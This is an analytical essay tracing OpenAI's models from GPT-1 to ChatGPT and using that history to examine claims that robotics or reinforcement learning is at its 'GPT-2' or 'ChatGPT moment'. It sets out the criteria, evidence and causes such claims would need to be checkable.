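# “GPT-2 moments” and other historical analogies for AI progress

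## What GPT-2 was, and what came between it and ChatGPT

A "GPT-2 moment" is a stage at which a general method visibly works but is still too unreliable for most products. The term comes from GPT-2, a text-generating program that the American AI laboratory OpenAI announced in February 2019. Nearly four years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a descendant of GPT-2, and large numbers of people began using it. People therefore also speak of a "ChatGPT moment", when a technology becomes easy to use and spreads widely. They apply both terms to robots, video generators and other new technologies.

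A stage claim is a statement that a technology is now where an earlier one was at a named point. Like any analogy, it has a source, the earlier case whose outcome is known, and a target, the case someone wants to judge. In "robots are at their GPT-2 moment", language models are the source and robots are the target. Weighing such a claim requires knowing what happened in the source, and in what order.

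### Language models, pretraining and GPT-1

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. It writes by adding one of the more likely words to the text and repeating the process. In practice, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a large set of numbers that training adjusts. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters.

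The goal of the training fits on one line. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the paper that introduced GPT-1 in June 2018, set out to maximise

Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the model can take into account, and Θ stands for the parameters. Put plainly, training shifts the parameters so that the words people really wrote get higher probabilities. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. This first and largest phase of training, on broad data and not on one task, is pretraining.

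OpenAI pretrained GPT-1, which had about 100 million parameters, on more than 7,000 unpublished books. It then fine-tuned the model separately for each task, with a shorter round of training on labelled examples. The results beat the previous best on 9 of 12 tasks, often set by systems built for a single task. For example, accuracy at picking the right ending for a short story rose from 77.6% to 86.5%. But GPT-1 was a tool for researchers, and each new use still needed its own labelled dataset.

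### GPT-2 and its staged release

GPT-2 used the same approach as the original GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To filter out low-quality pages, OpenAI used only those linked on the forum Reddit that other users had rated well enough.

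The larger change was that OpenAI left out the fine-tuning. It tested GPT-2 "zero-shot", meaning on tasks the model had not been specifically trained for. OpenAI reasoned that varied web text contains bits of translation, summary, and question and answer, so a model that predicts such text well should learn something of each task. GPT-2 did so to a degree. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it scored 63%, compared with a previous record of 59% and human scores above 95%. It did much worse on tasks less like plain text prediction, and a later OpenAI paper reported that it scored 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

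People noticed GPT-2 for its writing. It could continue a prompt for a page or more in fairly coherent prose, but it could also repeat itself, change the subject for no reason, or describe fires burning under water. OpenAI estimated that about half of the samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, and that results were worse on technical subjects. That 50% is probably the most useful single number to remember when someone calls another technology "GPT-2", because the method visibly worked but nobody could rely on it unattended.

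OpenAI did not release the full model at first because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the staged release that followed. OpenAI published versions with 124 million parameters in February 2019, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. The delay allowed time for tests. In one test by Cornell University researchers, which OpenAI reported in August, 72% of a group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. The 72% somewhat overstates the model's ability, because a person had picked which samples the readers saw. By August OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding the model was becoming less effective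 at preventing misuse. When the full model came out, OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

Legitimate uses were varied but small. Programmers used Deep TabNine, a tool based on GPT-2, to complete lines of code. Grammarly tried the model for grammar correction, and others used it to make poems, games and chatbots. One developer built a medical question-answering system, offered only as a proof of concept. From May 2019, anyone could type a prompt into the website TalktoTransformer and read the text that the released versions of GPT-2 generated in response. The public could therefore use a GPT model through a simple web page three and a half years before ChatGPT, which is a reason to doubt that ease of access alone explains ChatGPT's success.

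### GPT-3 and few-shot learning

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. The model kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged but had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. The team trained it on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of these came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which the team had filtered down to 570 gigabytes. The rest came from books, the English Wikipedia and web pages like those used to train GPT-2.

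The paper's main finding is in its title, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners". In few-shot learning, also called in-context learning, the user puts a few worked examples of a task into the prompt, followed by a new case for the model to complete. For example, the user types several English phrases with their French translations, then an English phrase alone, and the model translates it. No training takes place, so the model's parameters don't change. Brown and colleagues usually gave between 10 and 100 examples, because about that many fit into the 2,048 tokens the model could process at once.

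GPT-3's performance was uneven. On Natural Questions, a question-answering test, it scored 14.6% with no examples and 29.9% with several, compared with 4% for GPT-2 and 36.6% for a smaller model fine-tuned for the task. On TriviaQA, another question-answering test, it scored 71.2% and beat fine-tuned models. It added two-digit numbers without error and three-digit numbers correctly 80% of the time, but got only about a quarter of four-digit sums right. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of a workshop on GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data.

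Almost nobody could run a model of that size at home, and OpenAI did not publish it. Instead, on 11 June 2020, sixteen months after the announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI (2020) opened a paid interface, or API, through which a customer's software could send text to GPT-3 and get text back. Customers had to apply for access, which was free for the first two months. According to VentureBeat, the companies that had tried it before launch included the search firm Algolia, the study-aid company Quizlet, Reddit and the chatbot maker Replika. By September OpenAI (2020) had received tens of thousands of applications and had licensed the model to Microsoft. It described the interface as its first commercial product.

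### GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT

Over the next two years OpenAI changed how its models behaved as well as how much they could do. Early in 2022 it introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained on human-written answers and on people's ratings of the model's own answers, so that it followed instructions instead of merely continuing a text. OpenAI called the improved models that came next GPT-3.5. It published no paper giving their parameter count or listing their training data, so the series of published model sizes that began with GPT-1 ends with GPT-3.

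ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, let people use GPT-3.5 through a chat window on a website. Access was free, as *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024) notes. The service reached a million users in five days, compared with two and a half months for Instagram. People asked it questions and had it draft and correct their texts, and some researchers even named it as a co-author. After two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history, according to a Reuters report cited in *Can Grammarly and ChatGPT accelerate language change?* (2025).

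Later growth was also fast, but slower than that first burst suggests. According to a Korean news report, 문 (2026), *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, ChatGPT took a year to pass 100 million weekly users (a stricter measure than monthly users), then passed 200 million in August 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI had wanted a billion by the end of 2025 and reached it in July 2026. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users that September. The latest count, from early December 2026, is slightly higher and includes more than 100 million paying users, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by the Chinese outlet DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

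### How people saw GPT-2 and GPT-3 at the time

Told in this order, the story looks like a staircase. It did not look like one to the people on it.

The argument over GPT-2 in 2019 was mostly about danger and publicity. When the full model came out, The Next Web ran an article titled *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), a headline that matched the tone of much of the coverage. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the staged release set off a debate, although some researchers still recommend the tactic. Others were underwhelmed. On the day of the announcement, a commenter on the discussion site MetaFilter found it "somewhat depressing that there's no big new idea", in response to a post by latkes (2019) titled *Better Language Models and Their Implications*.

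GPT-3 met the same complaint from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), a keen user of GPT-2 who knew the field well. Within days, nostalgebraist published a post called "GPT-3: a disappointing paper", which described the model as "just a bigger GPT-2". In the discussion below the post, nostalgebraist argued that spending a few days preparing labelled examples usually gave better results than few-shot prompting, with a tiny fraction of the computing power. Nostalgebraist also argued that the smooth average in the paper hid many individual tasks on which a larger model helped little.

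Several readers objected. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that OpenAI had predicted in 2019 that the same design would become more capable and more general with size, and had now confirmed it. Another reply emphasized tasks that small models had failed and the largest one had suddenly succeeded at. The paper's arithmetic results fit that description, since the second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right only about half the time. So both sides agreed that the trend had continued, but they disagreed about whether few-shot learning was exciting. nostalgebraist later thought that the post had held up well. That view is defensible, because OpenAI did not get to ChatGPT by size alone and first trained its models further on human feedback.

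The essayist Gwern Branwen wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020 that the GPT-3 paper had met "remarkably little interest from researchers", and two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalled disappointment as the consensus. Branwen strongly believes in larger models and had a point to make, so "consensus" may be too strong. But the mood clearly improved once people could try GPT-3. In July 2020 *MIT Technology Review* ran the headline *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, and the paper won a best-paper award before the end of the year.

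Even the believers did not foresee ChatGPT. In the May 2022 essay, Branwen expected the large technology companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT came out six months later and prompted those companies to rush to do so. Branwen later called this the essay's most important wrong prediction, and added that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had realised how popular a somewhat improved InstructGPT with a more convenient web page would be.

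In 2019 GPT-2 was a new model with an uncertain future, and it came to be seen as a "moment" only after ChatGPT followed it. Anyone who says that a field such as robotics is at its GPT-2 moment is identifying the stage before the field's equivalent of ChatGPT exists, which nobody managed to do for GPT-2 itself.

### The intervals

| System | First announced | Parameters | Training text | Who could use it | Months to ChatGPT |
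|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | about 100 million | over 7,000 books | researchers | about 53 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 40 GB from 8 million web pages | anyone with the skills to run it, but the full model only from November 2019 | about 45 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens of web text, books and Wikipedia | approved customers, from June 2020 | about 30 |
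| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | November 2022 | unpublished | unpublished | anyone, free | 0 |

The gaps between releases grew, from 8 months between GPT-1 and GPT-2 to 15 between GPT-2 and GPT-3 and 30 between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. GPT-3 existed for about two thirds of the 45 months between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. That period shrinks to about 37 months if it is counted from GPT-2's full release in November 2019.

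In conversation, people usually leave out these details and mention only that ChatGPT came roughly four years after GPT-2. Someone then applies that interval to a new technology and says, "X is at GPT-2, so X will be everywhere in four years."

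## Working out what a stage claim says

Even the first half of "X is at GPT-2, so X will be everywhere in four years" is unclear. Most people who place a technology at GPT-2, or at its ChatGPT moment, do not explain which fact about those systems they mean. This matters in robotics, where executives, investors and reporters have for about three years been placing robots at widely different points between GPT-1 and ChatGPT.

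### What people have said about robots

People used famous products to mark stages of AI progress before they made such claims about robots. In 2023 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, compared ChatGPT to the arrival of the iPhone, according to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026). ChatGPT itself soon became the point of comparison. A little over a year after its release, Rafael Hostettler published *The GPT moment for robots is coming* on the website of the robot maker Devanthro. In November 2024 a magazine writer quoted in NextDraft's *Robotussin’* found that roboticists increasingly expected a ChatGPT moment of their own.

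Huang made the best-known version of the claim in January 2025 at CES, the annual electronics show in Las Vegas. "The ChatGPT moment for general robotics is just around the corner," he said, and he expected surprising breakthroughs within "the next several years", as quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO* (2025). He didn't say how to tell when the moment had come. He also had a commercial interest in the claim, since he introduced Cosmos in the same speech, a set of AI models that developers can use to generate artificial training data for robots and cars (Fortune, 2025).

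Two months later James Falkoff (2025), a venture investor with money in robots, disagreed. In *When will we get the ChatGPT of robotics?*, he expected the new AI techniques to spread through robotics gradually and to work alongside older methods for some time. He thought powerful general models would appear within a few years but would still need extra training data to do any specific task well.

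At CES 2026 Huang made a stronger and a weaker version of his claim. In its press release, NVIDIA (2026) quoted him as saying "The ChatGPT moment for robotics is here." On stage he said that the moment was "nearly here" for physical AI, meaning AI that acts through machines such as robots and cars. Fortune noted the difference and added that he had called the moment "around the corner" a year earlier. Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) quotes a further statement that comes closer to a definition, saying that the moment is when machines begin to "understand, reason and act in the real world". But that could cover many machines or none, depending on how strictly one reads "understand". Huang named robotaxis among the first to benefit, although Nvidia did not plan to start testing a robotaxi service with a partner until 2027.

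Three months later, another company placed the field at a much earlier stage. Physical Intelligence is building a robot foundation model, a single model trained on data from many robots and tasks and meant to control many kinds of robot. Its co-founder Quan Vuong discussed it in an April podcast episode, Y Combinator's *The GPT Moment for Robotics Is Here* (2026). Despite that title, the team calls this "the GPT-1 moment for robotics", according to the episode's description. The evidence was that robots could now do some tasks zero-shot that had required hundreds of hours of data collection the year before.

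Also in April, a Wired reporter visited the robotics startup Eka and was reminded of GPT-1 too. *When Robots Have Their ChatGPT Moment, Remember These Pincers* describes GPT-1 as often incoherent but with glimmers of general ability, and the reporter saw something similar in Eka's machines. One of them, reaching for a set of keys, touched the table with its grippers and slid them along the surface until it could close them around the keys. The comparison was the reporter's own, and the reporter did not know whether Eka's approach would lead to a breakthrough.

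Other observers chose later models. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era*, published no later than August 2026, compared robots to GPT-2 because they still struggled with simple tasks such as untangling cables and chopping vegetables. Anna Tutova's *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* (24 August 2026) profiled Skild AI, a Pittsburgh company whose software controls robots made by other firms. Tutova cited hundreds of robots working in factories and revenue of roughly $30 million in under six months of 2025. She presented Skild as proof that Huang had been right, but Nvidia is one of Skild's investors, which weakens that support.

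Four days after that, Chris Paxton saw signs of a “GPT moment” in robots that could copy a new task from a single demonstration (*In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, 2026). In September, Gao Yang, chief scientist of the Beijing startup Spirit AI, told Reuters that he expected to reach "the GPT-3.0 milestone by mid-2027", which implies that robots have not reached it yet (*Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year*, AsiaOne, 2026).

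Wang Xingxing, who runs the Chinese humanoid maker Unitree, has defined the ChatGPT moment more specifically than most, and has also changed his dates most often. In March 2026 he told Nvidia's developer conference that it would mean robots doing 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings, given only spoken or written instructions. He thought it was one to three years away at the fastest, according to Sina's *王兴兴GTC最新演讲* (2026). In July his earliest estimate was two to three years, according to TechNews' *宇樹：具身智慧「ChatGPT 時刻」或最快 2~3 年內到來* (2026). On 20 August he added a slow case of five or even ten years, according to Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez's *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots may be years from* (2026). By mid-October he expected the moment "within one or two years", according to TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027*.

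In July, Wang He, co-founder of Unitree's rival Galbot, put the "ChatGPT moment" for humanoid robots at the end of 2028. He expected models to succeed 70% to 80% of the time at tasks they hadn't been specifically trained for (China Daily, *Humanoid robots close to 'ChatGPT moment'*, 2026).

| Date | Speaker | Stage named | Criterion given | Speaker's stake | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | ChatGPT moment "just around the corner" | none | sells chips and software to robot makers | Fox Business |
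| Mar 2025 | James Falkoff, Converge | no "ChatGPT for robotics" in the near term | new uses without dedicated training | invests in robotics companies | Falkoff |
| Jan 2026 | Huang, press release | ChatGPT moment "here" | models that understand the world and reason | sells chips and software to robot makers | NVIDIA |
| Jan 2026 | Huang, on stage | ChatGPT moment "nearly here" | none | sells chips and software to robot makers | Fortune |
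| Mar 2026 | Wang Xingxing, Unitree | ChatGPT moment in 1 to 3 years at the fastest | 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings | makes humanoid robots | Sina |
| Apr 2026 | Physical Intelligence | GPT-1 | some tasks done zero-shot | builds a robot foundation model | Y Combinator |
| Apr 2026 | Wired reporter, on Eka | GPT-1 | glimmers of general physical ability | none apparent | *When Robots Have Their ChatGPT Moment, Remember These Pincers* |
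| Jul 2026 | Wang He, Galbot | ChatGPT moment by the end of 2028 | 70% to 80% success on untrained tasks | makes humanoid robots | China Daily |
| Jul 2026 | Wang Xingxing, Unitree | ChatGPT moment in 2 to 3 years at the fastest | direct work in most unfamiliar settings | makes humanoid robots | TechNews |
| by Aug 2026 | The Information | GPT-2 | trouble with many simple tasks | none apparent | The Information |
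| Aug 2026 | Wang Xingxing, Unitree | ChatGPT moment in 2 to 3 years at the fastest, 5 or 10 at the slowest | about 80% of tasks in an unfamiliar place | listed his company's shares that week | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Aug 2026 | Abhinav Gupta, Skild AI | ChatGPT moment real, but gradual | robots at work in factories | co-founded a company that sells robot software | Tutova |
| Aug 2026 | Chris Paxton | hints of a "GPT moment" | non-experts can teach a robot | writes a robotics newsletter | Paxton |
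| Sep 2026 | Gao Yang, Spirit AI | GPT-3 by mid-2027 | reasonable attempts at spoken requests | co-founded a company that builds robot software | AsiaOne |
| Oct 2026 | Wang Xingxing, Unitree | ChatGPT moment in 1 to 2 years | 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings | runs a listed robot maker | China Daily |

Taken at face value, stage claims about robots contradict each other. They place robots at the ChatGPT stage in January 2026, at the earlier GPT-1 stage in April, and at both the GPT-2 and ChatGPT stages by August.

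Self-interest explains some of the spread, but less than one might expect. Physical Intelligence has as much to gain from optimism as Nvidia does, yet it chose the earliest stage. A low stage can also appeal to investors, though, because it suggests that most of the growth is still to come. Wang gave his most cautious forecast the day after Unitree's shares rose 460% on their first day of trading, when he had little to gain from caution. These speakers are often describing different things, which is the larger problem.

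### Four meanings of a "moment"

A stage claim about robots can mean that the method works, that robots have reached a certain level of capability, that outsiders have access to the technology, or that the public has adopted it. Language models passed these points years apart, so two people can honestly name different stages for robots if they have different points in mind.

The method meaning concerns the training recipe. As Science Friday explained, more training data and computing power produced a big jump in the quality of language models, and robot companies hope the same will happen with robots. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were evidence for the recipe long before language models became a mass product. Physical Intelligence and the Wired reporter mostly seem to mean this, since they saw signs of general ability in machines that were not yet reliable. This is the most modest of the four meanings,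 because a method can work for years before anyone builds a good product with it.

Capability claims describe what a robot can do and usually include a number, such as Wang Xingxing's 80% or Wang He's 70% to 80%. The numbers make the claims easier to check, but they don't come from the history of ChatGPT, so the comparison adds little. A robot that does 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings would be impressive without it. China Daily's report on Galbot mixes capability with public awareness. It defines a ChatGPT moment as a breakthrough that carries a technology from a small circle into public awareness, then gives Wang He's success rate as the way to get there, although a robot could reach that rate in a laboratory without the public noticing.

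Paxton thinks the essence of a GPT moment is that someone without a doctorate in robotics can use a robot to solve their own problems. He thinks showing a robot a task is often better than describing it, because "put away the groceries" doesn't specify where the milk goes or how the jars should stand. One result he finds promising comes from Edward Johns and colleagues, who taught a robot a thousand tasks in one day with a single demonstration of each. But he adds that large language models picked up this kind of learning on their own, whereas developers often have to train robot models for it specifically.

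Outsiders gained access to language models in steps, and ChatGPT was one of the later ones. Fortune wrote of Huang's claim that the models behind ChatGPT had existed for several years, and that the ChatGPT moment came from the user experience. On that view, a field could already have good enough models without having had its ChatGPT moment.

Most listeners probably take "ChatGPT moment" to mean rapid adoption, since ChatGPT is famous for how fast people took it up. The claims about robots also look weakest on this reading. Sarah O'Connor's Financial Times column *When robots meet commercial reality* (2026), which also ran in The Irish Times as *Don't hold your breath for robots' ChatGPT moment* (2026), took Huang's phrase in this sense and concluded that the wait would be much longer. Chinese officials expected the country's factories to make more than 100,000 humanoid robots in all of 2026,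 according to China Daily. ChatGPT had 100 million users after two months. One robot can serve many people, but ChatGPT's figure is still about a thousand times larger.

O'Connor's reasons are mostly commercial. A business can start using a chatbot by paying a monthly subscription, while a robotic system takes planning, time and money. The American supermarket chain Kroger announced in November 2025 that it would close three of its eight robotic warehouses. Such warehouses need a steady volume of orders to recover their cost, and a company may have to forecast that volume years ahead. Robots that work beside people must also be safe, since a malfunction can injure someone. They must also be able to work a full shift, and Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot runs for about 90 minutes on a charge.

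The Kroger example is weaker than the rest of the argument, as O'Connor grants, because those warehouses are large fixed installations and the current excitement is about general-purpose machines. Humanoids could in theory fit into workplaces built for people, so a company could buy a few at a time instead of making one very large investment. She warns that a technology can work without being worth deploying. This is a strong objection to a claim about adoption but hardly affects a claim about method or capability.

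Skild answers this kind of doubt by saying that the ChatGPT moment is real but will arrive one deployment at a time, in Tutova's summary of Gupta's view. But ChatGPT was remarkable because it reached so many people at once, and a gradual rollout would not do that. Gupta and O'Connor therefore disagree less than the headlines suggest. Both expect robots to spread workplace by workplace, much as Falkoff did in 2025, and they disagree partly about whether to call that a moment.

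Agreeing on one meaning helps, but some disagreements remain. Suppose the stage depends only on how much training a new task requires. GPT-1 needed labelled data for each task, GPT-2 attempted some tasks without any, and GPT-3 needed only a few examples. In August 2026 Wang Xingxing said that Unitree's robots still needed retraining for every new task, which sounds like GPT-1. Physical Intelligence's zero-shot results sound more like GPT-2, although the company itself named GPT-1. The one-demonstration robots that Paxton describes sound like GPT-3. All three accounts date from the same five months. They could all be accurate, because they concern different robots and tasks, and robotics may be too broad a field to be at a single stage.

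### Rewriting a claim so that someone can check it

A listener can repair most stage claims by filling in three gaps:

- the feature that the speaker is comparing, stated so that it applies both to the earlier language model and to the robot;
- the evidence that would show it, preferably something that people outside the company can observe;
- a date by which to look.

Sometimes the speaker has supplied part of this already. Gao's claim about Spirit AI is a good one to start with, because it has a date and the beginnings of a criterion. Once robots reach the GPT-3 milestone, he said, a person will be able to speak to one and it will carry out "a series of reasonable physical actions to attempt the task". A checkable version might read:

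> By 30 June 2027, when someone from outside Spirit AI asks its robot aloud to do an everyday task it was not specifically trained for, the robot will take a sensible series of steps towards doing it at least half the time.

Two parts of this are additions to Gao's claim. He did not say that the tasks would be new to the robot, but without that condition the comparison with GPT-3 loses most of its point. He also gave no success rate. Half is a reasonable threshold because GPT-3's few-shot scores on factual questions fell on either side of it. Readers can choose another threshold, as long as they do so before seeing the results.

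Gao promised that robots would attempt tasks, but AsiaOne's report opens with the forecast that humanoids will be able to complete most general-purpose tasks as soon as next year. A robot that walks to the fridge, opens it and drops the milk has made a reasonable attempt but hasn't completed the task, so a fair test would count attempts and completions separately. It would also exclude Spirit AI's existing 90% success rate, because that figure covers simple tasks in structured living rooms.

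The headline adds to the confusion by changing Gao's GPT-3 to a "ChatGPT-style breakthrough". Gao separately estimated when robots would come into use. He expected the first industrial applications within one to two years and simple work in commercial services in about two years, and he called homes far harder than either. These estimates do not follow the timing of the language models. ChatGPT came 30 months after GPT-3, so taking the analogy literally would mean adding 30 months to mid-2027 and expecting the robot equivalent of ChatGPT around the end of 2029.

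Huang's "The ChatGPT moment for robotics is here" needs more work. The date is easy, because "here" in a press release of 5 January 2026 means that day. The feature is missing, so a listener has to try the possibilities. Adoption fails at once. If the feature is capability at Wang Xingxing's level, the claim fails too, because Wang was still placing that level years ahead in March and August. What remains is a claim about access, and a fairly generous version would be:

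> In January 2026, other companies can use Nvidia's published models to build robots that do useful tasks without separate training for each one.

The announcement named Boston Dynamics, Caterpillar, LG Electronics and others as showing new machines built on Nvidia's technology. This establishes that outside firms use the tools. Someone would still have to find out how many of their robots can handle a task they have not trained for. Even if many could, ChatGPT would be the wrong comparison, because software that other companies build into their products has more in common with OpenAI's paid interface to GPT-3.

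Huang's slogan can't support a forecast because it didn't come with a test. That isn't a fault in the slogan itself, since he was giving a sales talk and nobody expects a slogan to come with one.

Wang Xingxing's claim benefits from a stated criterion, but he did not specify which tasks count, how many tries a robot gets or how long it may take. A robot could also meet the criterion by doing 80% of tasks in 80% of settings and failing at everything else, which means succeeding in only 64% of all combinations of task and setting. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports only the 80% figure for tasks, which makes the test look slightly different. Wang said in October that Unitree had not deployed its robots on a large scale because they still fell short in both efficiency and versatility. His criterion covers only versatility, so a robot could pass it and still be too slow for commercial use.

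Because Wang has kept roughly the same criterion, we can compare his forecasts over time. In August 2025 he expected the moment within five years at the latest. A year later his slow case was ten years, and less than eight weeks after that he expected the moment within a year or two. We can't compare Huang's "around the corner" and his later "nearly here" in the same way.

Wang also explained the last change, according to China Daily. OpenAI had released GPT-6, Unitree was trying it on various robots with good results, and he thought GPT-7 might solve the remaining problems in 2027. This argument differs from the usual analogy. Wang still expected robots to follow the path that language models took, but he was now also counting on a language model to run them.

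## Checking whether the cause of the earlier progress is present

Wang Xingxing may be wrong about GPT-7, but he named something that would make robots better. Most people who place robots at GPT-2 point out that robots today resemble language models in 2019, without naming anything that would improve them, and leave listeners to assume that the next few years will go the same way. That follows only if whatever drove progress in language models is also present in robotics.

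In her 1983 structure-mapping theory, the psychologist Dedre Gentner argued that an analogy carries over relations between things and drops most features of the things themselves. People who compare an atom to the solar system infer that electrons circle the nucleus because it attracts them, but not that the nucleus is hot and yellow. She also argued that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system, especially a causal one, and that they draw new conclusions by filling in the rest of that system in the case they are trying to understand. She called a match based only on surface features a match of mere appearance.

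Being impressive in a demonstration but unreliable in use is a surface feature that GPT-2 shared with a robot arm from 1961. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 post, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls that Heinrich Ernst built a computer-controlled arm and hand at MIT that picked up blocks and stacked them. No large increase in what Ernst's arm could learn from was coming in 1961, and more than sixty years later the usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close.

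### What took GPT-2 to GPT-3

People had already written the text for GPT-3 for their own reasons and put it online, so OpenAI mainly had to collect and filter it. The training objective, predicting the next token, was the same whatever the text was about, so OpenAI could train on pages about cooking and tax law without designing a separate task for each.

The returns were also predictable. In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its size, data or computing power grows. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law. Each doubling of the data lowered the error by about 6%, provided the model was large enough to use it. OpenAI could therefore estimate how much better a bigger model would be before paying to train it.

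Finally, OpenAI was able to spend more after GPT-2. Microsoft had agreed in July 2019 to invest a billion dollars in the company, and GPT-2 was small enough that OpenAI could still afford a model a hundred times its size. A field that already spends all the money it can raise cannot increase its spending like that again.

These conditions depended on each other. The text would have been far less useful without an objective that could use all of it, and the spending would have been hard to justify without the curve. A technology can have one or two of these conditions and still not progress as language models did.

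### A forecast for reinforcement learning

One well-known forecast does try to show that the same cause is present. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predicted in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* that reinforcement learning would soon advance as language models had with GPT-3. Their company, Mechanize, works on training tasks for AI models, so they were also forecasting demand for their own product.

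In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers call a task, together with its setting and scoring, an environment. Barnett and colleagues thought that laboratories in 2025 were using reinforcement learning much as people had used language models before GPT-3. In both cases, developers pretrained a general model and then tuned it on a narrow set of tasks, and the gains faded outside those tasks. Barnett and colleagues expected training across thousands of varied environments to produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new work.

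They estimated how much practice this would take. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its R1 model on about 600,000 mathematics problems. Suppose a person needs five minutes for each:

600,000 × 5 minutes = 3,000,000 minutes = 50,000 hours ≈ 5.7 years

That is roughly six years of continuous work. The reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, while matching the computation used to pretrain a leading model would take about 6 × 10²⁶, a thousand times as many. If the amount of practice grows in proportion to the computation, the model would need about 6,000 years' worth of tasks. Barnett and colleagues gave 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude.

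The weak point is the assumption that the number of tasks grows in step with computing power. DeepSeek had its model attempt each problem several times, and if a later developer doubles the number of attempts, the same computing power uses up half as many tasks. The paper acknowledges this. It also compares the total with large software projects such as *Grand Theft Auto V*, which it puts at around 10,000 years of human effort. Those are presumably working years, whereas the six years for R1 count all 24 hours of the day. At 2,000 working hours a year, R1's 50,000 hours is 25 years, and a thousand times that is 25,000. This difference is within the estimate's intended margin of a factor of ten or so, but it makes the match with software projects less close.

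Two of the conditions behind GPT-3 were clearly present. Reinforcement learning made up a small share of the cost of a model, so a company could increase it many times over before the total cost rose much. A single objective was also available for tasks whose answers a program could check. But nobody had thousands of years' worth of scored tasks, and Barnett and colleagues offered no scaling law for predicting how much the extra training would improve a model.

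They proposed to address the shortage with "replication training", in which a model receives a detailed specification of existing software and must write a program that behaves exactly like the original. This makes scoring simple. They suggested starting with small command-line tools for encryption and moving on to websites, professional software and games. The main parallel in their argument is that the internet is full of software, as it is full of text. The parallel is inexact because a web page is ready for pretraining once downloaded, whereas engineers have to write good tests for each replication task. Barnett and colleagues concede that writing these tests takes substantial effort, that copying existing software is an unusual job, and that the resulting models might still be poor at management and planning outside software.

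Laboratories did scale up reinforcement learning after the forecast. Less than three weeks later, xAI released Grok 4 and said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining. In December 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had built more than 1,800 training environments for its V3.2 model and had spent over a tenth as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. By late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is close to what Barnett and colleagues hoped replication training would achieve.

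It is harder to say how much of that progress came from replication training. The newer models also had better pretraining, and the leading laboratories publish little about their training tasks, so its role may have been central or marginal. The progress came through a series of releases, none of which stands out as GPT-3 did. The forecast looks right about the direction of progress, and about software in particular, but it is a less decisive test of the analogy because several causes were operating at once.

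### The 100,000-year gap in robot data

Robotics is short of data too, and by a much larger margin. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, UC Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) reports that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train current models. He credits this estimate to Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. The largest comparable robot dataset at the time held about one year of data, which people and robots had collected in under a year. At that rate, Goldberg wrote, a ChatGPT-sized robot dataset would take 100,000 years to collect.

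Robots can't simply learn from the web, because they need video matched with the motor commands that produced each movement. Goldberg reviews the possible sources of this data. People can steer robots by remote control, but this is slow. Simulations work well for flying and walking but poorly for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make the gripper drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but recovering exact finger movements from flat images is an unsolved problem.

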